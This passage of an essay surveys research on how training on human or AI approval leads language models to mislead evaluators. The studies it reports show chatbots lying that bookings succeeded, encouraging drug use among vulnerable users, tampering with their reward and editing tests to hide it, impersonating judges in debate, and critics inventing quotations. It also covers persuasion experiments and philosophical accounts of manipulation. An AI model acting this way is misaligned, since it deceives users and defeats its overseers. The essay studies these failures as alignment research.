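The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Models trained on correctness instead produced wrong outputs that misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

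### Whether the training setup was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the reading task's passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

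They then repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, used a newer model with room for the text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for much of the improvement in accuracy, but not all of the difference from the original result.

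The original researchers replied to the critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should get so little of the passage. A developer would normally want a model to have the document it is being asked about.

The human result still stands, because the evaluators had the whole passage and the trained model misled them anyway. But the critique suggests a different explanation for it. The model could seldom find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments were. When both had the full passage, being right became a good way to earn a high score. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, however, so we don't know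 whether the 28% of answers their corrected model still got wrong would have been easier or harder to catch than before.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, although the training code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not rerun this training without these limits. However, the reward was a rule the researchers had written to imitate evaluators, so the experiment doesn't show what training on people's actual judgements of programs would have done.

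### Users whose approval is easy to win

Developers can also train on feedback from a chatbot's users, such as thumbs-up clicks. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect. The evaluator is then the person in the conversation, so the system can learn about them before they rate it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, who approved or disapproved, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

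They built four kinds of conversation and found a different problem in each:

- In therapy-style chats, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit theft.
- As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, which users could not see for themselves.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
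- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model rarely showed most of it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems. The booking assistant's false claims are deceptive inflation because they exploit what the user can't observe.

In another version of the therapy chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harm among the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough to produce this targeting. Suppose approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1. Good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96, harmful encouragement for everyone earns −0.96, and giving each group what it rewards earns 1.00.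 Targeting adds only 0.04 to the average, but it doesn't reduce the reward from the other 98%, so the reward includes no penalty for it.

Targeting is also hard to notice because it raises overall approval in this example only from 98% to 100%. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) on a model that targeted 2% of users, and found no increase in either.

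Their attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

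An online critic objected that the researchers had directly told the chatbot who was manipulable. The description of each vulnerable user implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The critic called the work a toy demonstration and suggested a different lesson, that the user and the rater should not be the same person.

Micah Carroll, who led the study with Marcus Williams, conceded that the descriptions were a poor design choice and confounded the results. But he argued that they had probably not made manipulation easier to learn, because telling a safety-trained model that someone is gullible makes it more careful with them at first. The descriptions also didn't say that harmful encouragement would win approval, so the model had to discover this. In preliminary follow-up experiments without the direct label, he said, models still identified the vulnerable users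 and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. He agreed that researchers still needed to test models that get only weak hints that a user is vulnerable, or have to find out by talking to them.

The reply answers the narrow objection better than the broad one. The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond and assumed that 2% of them would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that training can find exploitable approval where it exists, but not how common it is among real users.

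It also applies less directly to paid evaluators. A system usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most evaluators share, and the false booking claims required no targeting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened outside the laboratory on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and said on 2 May that it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

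OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. This fits the concern that approval can rise while the model gets worse, since the comparison test also measured approval.

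The episode is weaker evidence about the cause because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account was an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the model targeted vulnerable people or made its mistakes harder to detect. But Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence about paid evaluators, accept that incentives to mislead people have affected production systems, and attribute this to training on user feedback.

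### When good answers carry a bias with them

Training can go wrong even when evaluators correctly choose the better answer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study a model whose better answers also contain something unwanted. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model may learn to favour both the quality and the unwanted feature. Because the answers come from the model being trained, its own habits shape its training data.

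The researchers deliberately gave a small model such a habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse answer that did not. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer with the worst.

In 41% of the pairs, the winning answer mentioned "AI" and the losing answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar split, at 36% and 1.3%. After training, the share of all answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

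GPT-4.1's choices as the judge were sensible. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings learned nearly the opposite preference, choosing the answer with "AI" 77% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues obtained similar effects with nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and a wish to avoid being shut down. For these they used best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Even a weak link between quality and bias was enough. When answers that mentioned "AI" were only slightly better, keeping the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the share didn't rise.

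Unbiased reward models didn't solve the problem, because they also gave higher scores to the better answers, which contained the bias. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons helped by the fifth round. By then both answers in most pairs contained the bias, so the comparisons no longer rewarded it. But the answers also improved more slowly, as they did with two reward models designed to resist such errors.

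Despite its name, alignment tampering can happen even if the model doesn't know it is in training. Evaluators were right to prefer the better answers, so it also isn't manipulation in the sense of raising approval by something other than merit. The first problem, feedback that doesn't identify what evaluators value, can therefore corrupt a system even when nobody has influenced the evaluators.

Judging reasons might help here, because an evaluator could say that an answer was useful but that the reference to Coca-Cola was out of place, and developers could train on that comment separately. This would work only for biases that evaluators notice. The experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises, because the researchers built the link between quality and bias into the model. They say it is an open question whether this link emerges in standard training, though they cite earlier work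 in which reward models trained to favour truthful statements also showed a political bias.

### Evidence that preference training need not increase deception

If training on preferences generally made models more deceptive, versions released before and after it should differ in how deceptive they are. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared such versions on one form of deception. When asked for dangerous instructions, some models appear to comply but give deliberately wrong ones. The researchers offered each model a choice between faking an answer this way, refusing, and actually helping.

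In two families of models, Tülu-3 and MiroThinker, versions trained on preferences through DPO faked slightly less often than earlier versions trained to imitate good answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the wider set of models tested, the tendency to fake was also unrelated to a separate measure of how readily a model lies.

This is evidence against the idea that preference training makes models more dishonest in every respect. It is weaker evidence on whether preference training leads models to manipulate evaluators. Faking an answer to a dangerous request deceives a malicious user, often for a good reason, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary preference data to reward it. Two model families are also too few to rule out an effect in others.

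The same experiments show that AI judges also have exploitable weaknesses. The researchers asked models to fake harmful answers and gave the answers to judges that developers use to detect dangerous content. The fakes fooled all the judges, and more capable models produced more convincing ones. But simple detectors that examined the models' internal activity reliably identified the deception.

Wen and colleagues had less success with such detectors. Theirs worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models from their own experiment. One possible reason is that a model can produce a misleading answer without representing it internally as false. A detector that looks for lies would miss such an answer, even if the answer misled people as effectively as a lie.

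The critic of the user-feedback study cited further contrary evidence from Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded bad behaviour, to see whether they would go on to tamper with their own reward. The model trained on the whole series did so in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also edited the tests to hide the change. Carroll guessed that tampering was harder for those models to discover, whereas his simulated users rewarded small steps towards manipulation. If he is right, the amount of manipulation depends heavily on whether the system can reach it gradually from what it already does.

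### Testing frontier models with well-paid evaluators

Researchers could settle the question for current frontier models by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks. One would learn from people's approval, and the other from answers the researchers had checked independently. They would need the second copy because any further training changes how a model writes, and polished writing alone could make mistakes harder to see.

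The tasks would have to be hard enough that specialists sometimes get them wrong, and the researchers would need another way to establish the answers, such as unpublished experimental results. The evaluators would be specialists with full access to the documents and tools the model used. They would have as much time as they wanted, and most of their pay would depend on being right. If they still approved more of the first copy's mistakes, haste and low pay would be poor explanations.

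The dispute over the reading experiment suggests that half of the tasks should also be ones the model can do and half ones it can't. If undetected mistakes increased only on the tasks it can't do, training would be producing persuasive errors mainly where the model couldn't win approval with a correct answer. Developers could then limit the damage by leaving such tasks out of training or rewarding the model for admitting that it doesn't know. If undetected mistakes also increased on the easier tasks, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists' view.

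A large developer could afford the experiment. Suppose evaluators approve 30% of the wrong answers from the copy trained on checked answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 40% for the other copy, researchers would need about 350 wrong answers from each. They would mix in as many correct answers so that evaluators couldn't just reject everything. At one hour per answer and $200 an hour, the 1,400 judgements would cost $280,000, not counting the feedback used in training. Detecting a rate of 35% would take about four times as many judgements, so finding no difference in a smaller study would be only weak evidence that none exists.

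Some evaluators should also talk to the model before rating its answers, while others rate answers from a model that has no information about them. If undetected mistakes increased only in the first group, developers could reduce the risk by keeping users' ratings out of training. If they increased in both groups, the model would be exploiting weaknesses that evaluators share.

Questions about values have no answer key, so evaluators' later, better-informed judgements would have to serve as the standard for their first ones. Independent experts should supply the facts the evaluators lacked at first. If the model supplied those facts and had changed what the evaluators valued, it could make their first and later judgements agree.

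## When explaining changes the evaluator's values

Explanations are meant to change people's minds. If a patient learns that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and stops approving of the answer that recommended it, the explanation has worked as intended. A change in approval therefore doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the evaluator. An explanation that changes what the evaluator cares about is harder to judge, because developers wanted the feedback to convey the values the evaluator already had.

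Suppose a care home asks an AI system how to stop residents with dementia from getting lost. The system recommends sewing tracking tags into their clothes without telling them. An evaluator objects that it is wrong to track people without their consent. The system answers that eleven residents wandered off last year and two of them broke bones, that most families support the tags, and that a tag weighs less than a coin. All of this is true, and the evaluator withdraws the objection. The system never mentions that most of the residents who could still answer said no when the home asked them about the tags.

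### What counts as manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what people do without any deliberation, as in popular stories about hypnosis and subliminal advertising. The care-home evaluator did deliberate, so the system didn't bypass reason in this sense. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The evaluator knew that the system was arguing for the tags but not that it had left out the residents' answers, so this probably counts as manipulation under their definition. But every explanation leaves something out,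 and readers usually can't see what, so the definition could count ordinary explanations as manipulation too. It also misses nagging and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice.

Other philosophers agree that manipulation conflicts with reason but don't require it to bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. One test is whether the system would have found other true statements and argued just as hard for the tags if they had been a bad idea. If so, its case for them didn't depend on their merits. "Deliberately" is hard to apply to a system that may have no intentions. Michael Klenk's account requires only that the manipulator disregard whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. Training that reinforces arguments because they win approval comes close to this, even if nobody meant to mislead.

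On the trickery account, a manipulator gets somebody to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. Even true statements can count as trickery. In Robert Noggle's early version, attention is faulty when people dwell on things that matter less to their choice. The evaluator's attention may have been faulty in this way, because they heard four points in favour of the tags and nothing about the residents' refusals. But judging whether it was faulty requires deciding how much a refusal matters compared with a broken hip. Developers ask evaluators for feedback because they can't settle such questions themselves.

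The pressure account covers emotional blackmail, nagging and other ways of making disagreement unpleasant without forcing anyone. The system could have applied this pressure using only true statements, by answering each objection with another page to read or implying that the next injury would be the evaluator's fault. The calm list of facts applies no such pressure, but it could still be manipulative in another way, since most of the account's supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

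A developer can't reliably use any of these accounts to judge whether the system manipulated the evaluator from the conversation alone, because they would also need to know what the system left out and whether it would have argued as well for the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, finding the feature that prompted the complaint matters more than agreeing on a definition. In the care home case, that feature is the missing survey, which a developer could look for.

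Even with the survey included, the evaluator might read about the refusals, withdraw the objection anyway and care less about consent from then on. The evaluator would have disapproved of that change beforehand but would welcome it afterwards, so the developer has to decide which judgement to follow.

### Why changing the person can pay

The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment found users whose approval was already easy to win, but a system could also make people easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this possibility with a model in which people's values can change, partly because of what the system does. If the system takes action a_t at step t, and the person's state of mind at that step is θ_t, one natural objective is

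total reward = Σ R(θ_t, a_t)

R(θ, a) is the score the person would give action a while in state of mind θ. The formula adds up people's approval at each moment, as a service does when it trains on clicks.

In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. The two Bobs disagree about what the system should do:

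| Who is judging | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Over T steps, doing nothing earns 10T. Always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and 100 at each later step, when he approves, for a total of 100(T − 1) − 100. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 compared with 0), but showing conspiracy theories earns more over three steps (100 compared with 30) and over ten (800 compared with 100).

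Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than the system could ever earn without it, the best policy for this objective over a long enough period is to change the person.

Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can cause other problems. For example, a recommender that considers only the next step will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets approval immediately and loses users' trust only later.

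If the final Bob judges everything that happened, the system benefits from changing him even over a single step, because it earns 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with RLHF for language models, since people judge an answer after reading it. The care-home evaluator also gives a rating after the argument has had its effect, so the rating doesn't reflect the earlier objection. The incentive in ordinary RLHF is narrower than in Bob's case, though. The system gains only from changes that occur while someone reads the answer, and it gains nothing if the same person is easier to please next week.

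Adding up the scores makes sense only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible. A critic might say that Bob should score becoming a believer at −1,000 instead of −100 if he really hated the idea. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own score, and Bob could lower his again, without end.

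### Choosing whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's possible selves do the judging, and they find fault with all eight.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they approve more later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
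| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early values, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values further, and can still push them in unwanted directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their values develop | May allow little more than doing nothing |
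| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person into someone else |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

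Even a system that judges outcomes by people's initial values can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

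The last objective in the table is the researchers' own proposal. It protects Bob, because his present self would reject any policy that showed him conspiracy theories. But it also rules out some help that people would later be glad of. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. She scores a nudge at −100 when she is tired and at 100 when she is energetic. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on these scores can do both.

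The proposal could even forbid a warning about warfarin. If the uninformed patient counts as one of the selves and would rather not hear a list of drug interactions, the system must not give the warning. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of values. But they say current methods of learning from feedback don't separate the two, so a developer who relied on those methods might not be able to exempt changes of belief from the rule.

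The paper's examples are small and use invented numbers, so it can't show how often real systems would benefit from changing people. It does show that a developer who knew exactly what people would say in every state of mind still wouldn't know which state to trust. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

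### Values in unfamiliar situations

Bob has a definite opinion about every option in both states of mind, but Wei Dai doubts that real people's values cover every option. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he compares human values to an image classifier. A classifier may label ordinary photographs well and still fail on an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool it. Classifiers also tend to fail on images unlike those they learned from. Dai sees no reason to expect people's sense of what is good to be more robust.

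If he is right, even a system whose only goal is to help could do damage. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent pleasures more addictive than today's video games. Its search for what people like most would in effect be a search for cases where their judgement fails. Someone might also ask it for moral arguments and receive ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

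The other problem Dai raises is deliberate corruption, in which people use their AI systems to change others' values to their own advantage. He thinks attack is easier than defence because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values. A defender has no comparable test, since nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful information.

One commenter thought the comparison with classifiers was too pessimistic, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't know enough to judge. Such reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, while classifiers can fail on images almost identical to their training data. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe.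 He gave cults and Nazism as possible examples of people overcoming this safeguard in others, and expected a more powerful search for persuasive arguments to overcome it more often.

Another commenter asked how someone's values could be wrong when they are the standard for judging right and wrong. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai answered that values apply to people's mental picture of the world, and that when the picture breaks down, a judgment based on it doesn't reflect what the person really values. He admitted he couldn't define this formally.

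A third reply argued that the problem has no solution if people can never recognise the cases in which their values fail, and that if they can, an AI system with an accurate model of them could too. But people may recognise a failure only in retrospect, when the developer may already have trained on the mistaken judgement.

The classifier comparison gives us reason to worry that people's moral judgement may fail in situations far enough from everyday life, but we can't use it to estimate how far. Experiments on persuasion have the more modest aim of measuring how much AI systems can change people's views on familiar political questions.

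### How persuasive AI systems are now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a person, an AI system told to persuade them using information, or a chatbot discussing something non-political. Persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, participants rated the same position again.

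The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the change in agreement compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
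|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

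In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

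These results are worrying for anyone who wants people to judge long explanations, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers with no duty to check anything, not trained evaluators. An evaluator with documents, time and a bonus for accuracy might resist persuasion better, although Wen and colleagues' evaluators had some of these advantages and still approved many wrong answers. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also told to persuade, so the results don't show that training on approval would produce the same skill.

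The political experiments measured agreement with policies, which can change while values stay the same. Someone who comes to support a policy after learning that it saves lives may have valued lives just as much before. The changes also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

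Even if an explanation's effect on evaluators fades, that would do little to protect training. Developers collect an evaluator's rating minutes after the explanation, when its effect is strongest, and the rating stays in the data after the evaluator's opinion has drifted back. Evaluators may also read the same model's explanations every working day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

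### Telling learning from corruption

Asking people whether they endorse a change isn't enough to tell the two apart, because Bob and Diana both object beforehand and approve afterwards. If the system needs only their approval afterwards, it is allowed to change both of them, and if it also needs their approval beforehand, it is allowed to change neither.

It would help if developers asked evaluators beforehand what should change their minds, as well as what they think. The care-home evaluator might say that evidence of the residents' wishes would matter but that the families' opinions wouldn't. If the evaluator then dropped their objection after a message about families and broken bones, they would have changed their mind for reasons they had not endorsed. The message might still have given them a good reason they hadn't thought of, but the developer would know to look more closely.

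As an outside check, a second group who haven't talked to the system could judge the case after reading a neutral summary of the same facts, including the residents' refusals. If 60% of evaluators drop their objection after talking to the system, but only 20% do so after reading the summary, either the omission or the system's way of arguing probably explains much of the difference. Some of the difference could be legitimate, because a conversation, unlike a summary, can answer a person's particular doubts.

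To find out, researchers could have the system argue against the tags to a third group, again using only true statements. If it changed people's views about as much in that direction, its persuasiveness would not be evidence for either side. Developers could also train on the second group's judgements, so that the people scoring the system would not be exposed to its argument. Decoupled approval similarly tries to prevent a system's actions from affecting the feedback on those actions.

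Dai has proposed something similar on a larger scale. AI systems would learn from idealised people who live in safe, familiar surroundings, and would disregard real people's values where those values had been corrupted. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter's commentary, agrees that the problem is real. But in many circumstances he would rather trust people who have to live with the results than people reasoning about them from afar, and he hopes that training the supervisors can solve much of the problem.

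His objection also applies to the smaller test. People who have never cared for someone with dementia might keep objecting to the tags only because they don't know what it's like to spend a night searching for a missing resident. Researchers could instead recruit relatives and staff from other care homes, some of which use tags, and include residents who can still say what they want. These people would know what was at stake without having heard the system's case for the tags.

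## Whether helping evaluators or changing the training closes the gap

People from other care homes can judge the tracking tags without hearing the system's case for them, but they also miss anything useful in that case. Debate is meant to protect evaluators by having them hear an opponent's objections alongside the system's case. Decoupled approval and MONA change what training rewards, so that a system gains less from influencing its evaluators. Some researchers instead teach people to give judgements that an algorithm can interpret correctly.

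Some of these remedies add information about people's values, while others only stop training from corrupting the information already there. A patient who has never heard of drug interactions can't tell a system how much they matter, even if nobody can manipulate that patient.

### How debate could help

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a system argue before a judge, and whatever one wins, the other loses. If one copy recommends ibuprofen, the other can object that ibuprofen may cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. A system seeking approval had no reason to mention this risk, but an opponent can help itself win by raising it. Patients usually know which medicines they take, so they can see that the objection matters without knowing any pharmacology.

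Suppose patients approve of the friendly ibuprofen answer 90% of the time and of the careful answer, which asks about other medicines, 60% of the time. Training on those judgements favours the ibuprofen answer. Now suppose the warfarin objection cuts approval of the ibuprofen answer to 30%, while the best objection to the careful answer cuts its approval only to 50%. Training would then favour the careful answer. Debate would have added information, because patients' judgements would reflect their wish to avoid bleeding. It would also have reduced manipulation, because training would no longer reward leaving out warfarin.

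This depends on how well the judge resists bad objections. If a false but frightening objection cut approval of the careful answer to 20%, the ibuprofen answer would win again, even though the true objection had lowered its approval by more.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged and which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a future system might surpass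 its overseers.

The same model acted as the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

For comparison, they also trained the solver with the same judge but no critic, and directly on the correct answers. Accuracy on problems not used in training peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers.

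The gain of two percentage points is small, and the evidence for it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak, but without one it fell even as the solver's reward kept rising. On a task with no answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its gains is more useful to them than one that briefly does well.

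The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if verdicts match the truth exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge now accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, approval rises from 72% to 92% but the coefficient falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

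The solver trained without a critic had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't learn these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

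Two simpler remedies failed. In a preliminary test, the solver exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. This is discouraging because RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Making the solver write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that keeping to the format used up some of the model's capacity for mathematics.

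### When the critic misleads the judge

In early experiments with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more, so the critic soon won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a critic would exploit the judge unless something restrained it.

Even with the limits, the critic didn't become honest. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and others to give the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both kinds behaved alike, because a critic earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. They pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same work,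 adds that critics used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions over a "catastrophic" flaw.

They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they could tolerate a critic that lies if the solver still improves. This is a fair defence of the method for mathematics, but a word limit also cuts short honest critics. A hundred words may be enough to point out a wrong sign but too few to explain to a care-home evaluator why a survey of residents should outweigh their families' views.

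Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting that verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy under the weakened judge to nearly the level reached under the ordinary judge without a reply.

A separate experiment used the correct answers to set the critic's reward, without showing the critic those answers. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly. Recognising mistakes was therefore not the main obstacle, so a more capable critic might not help unless the judge also improved.

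Wells and colleagues (2026), whose concurrent work Kenton and colleagues discuss, saw a worse version of the same problem. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

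Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver and judge in that experiment could already solve most of the easier problems, so there was less for debate to improve. Still, both experiments show that a solver's answers can improve while its critic misleads the judge. Researchers can detect this in mathematics by checking the answers, but if the solver were giving advice about consent or risk, they would see only that the judge had become stricter and couldn't easily tell whether the stricter judgments were justified.

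### Human judges and questions without answers

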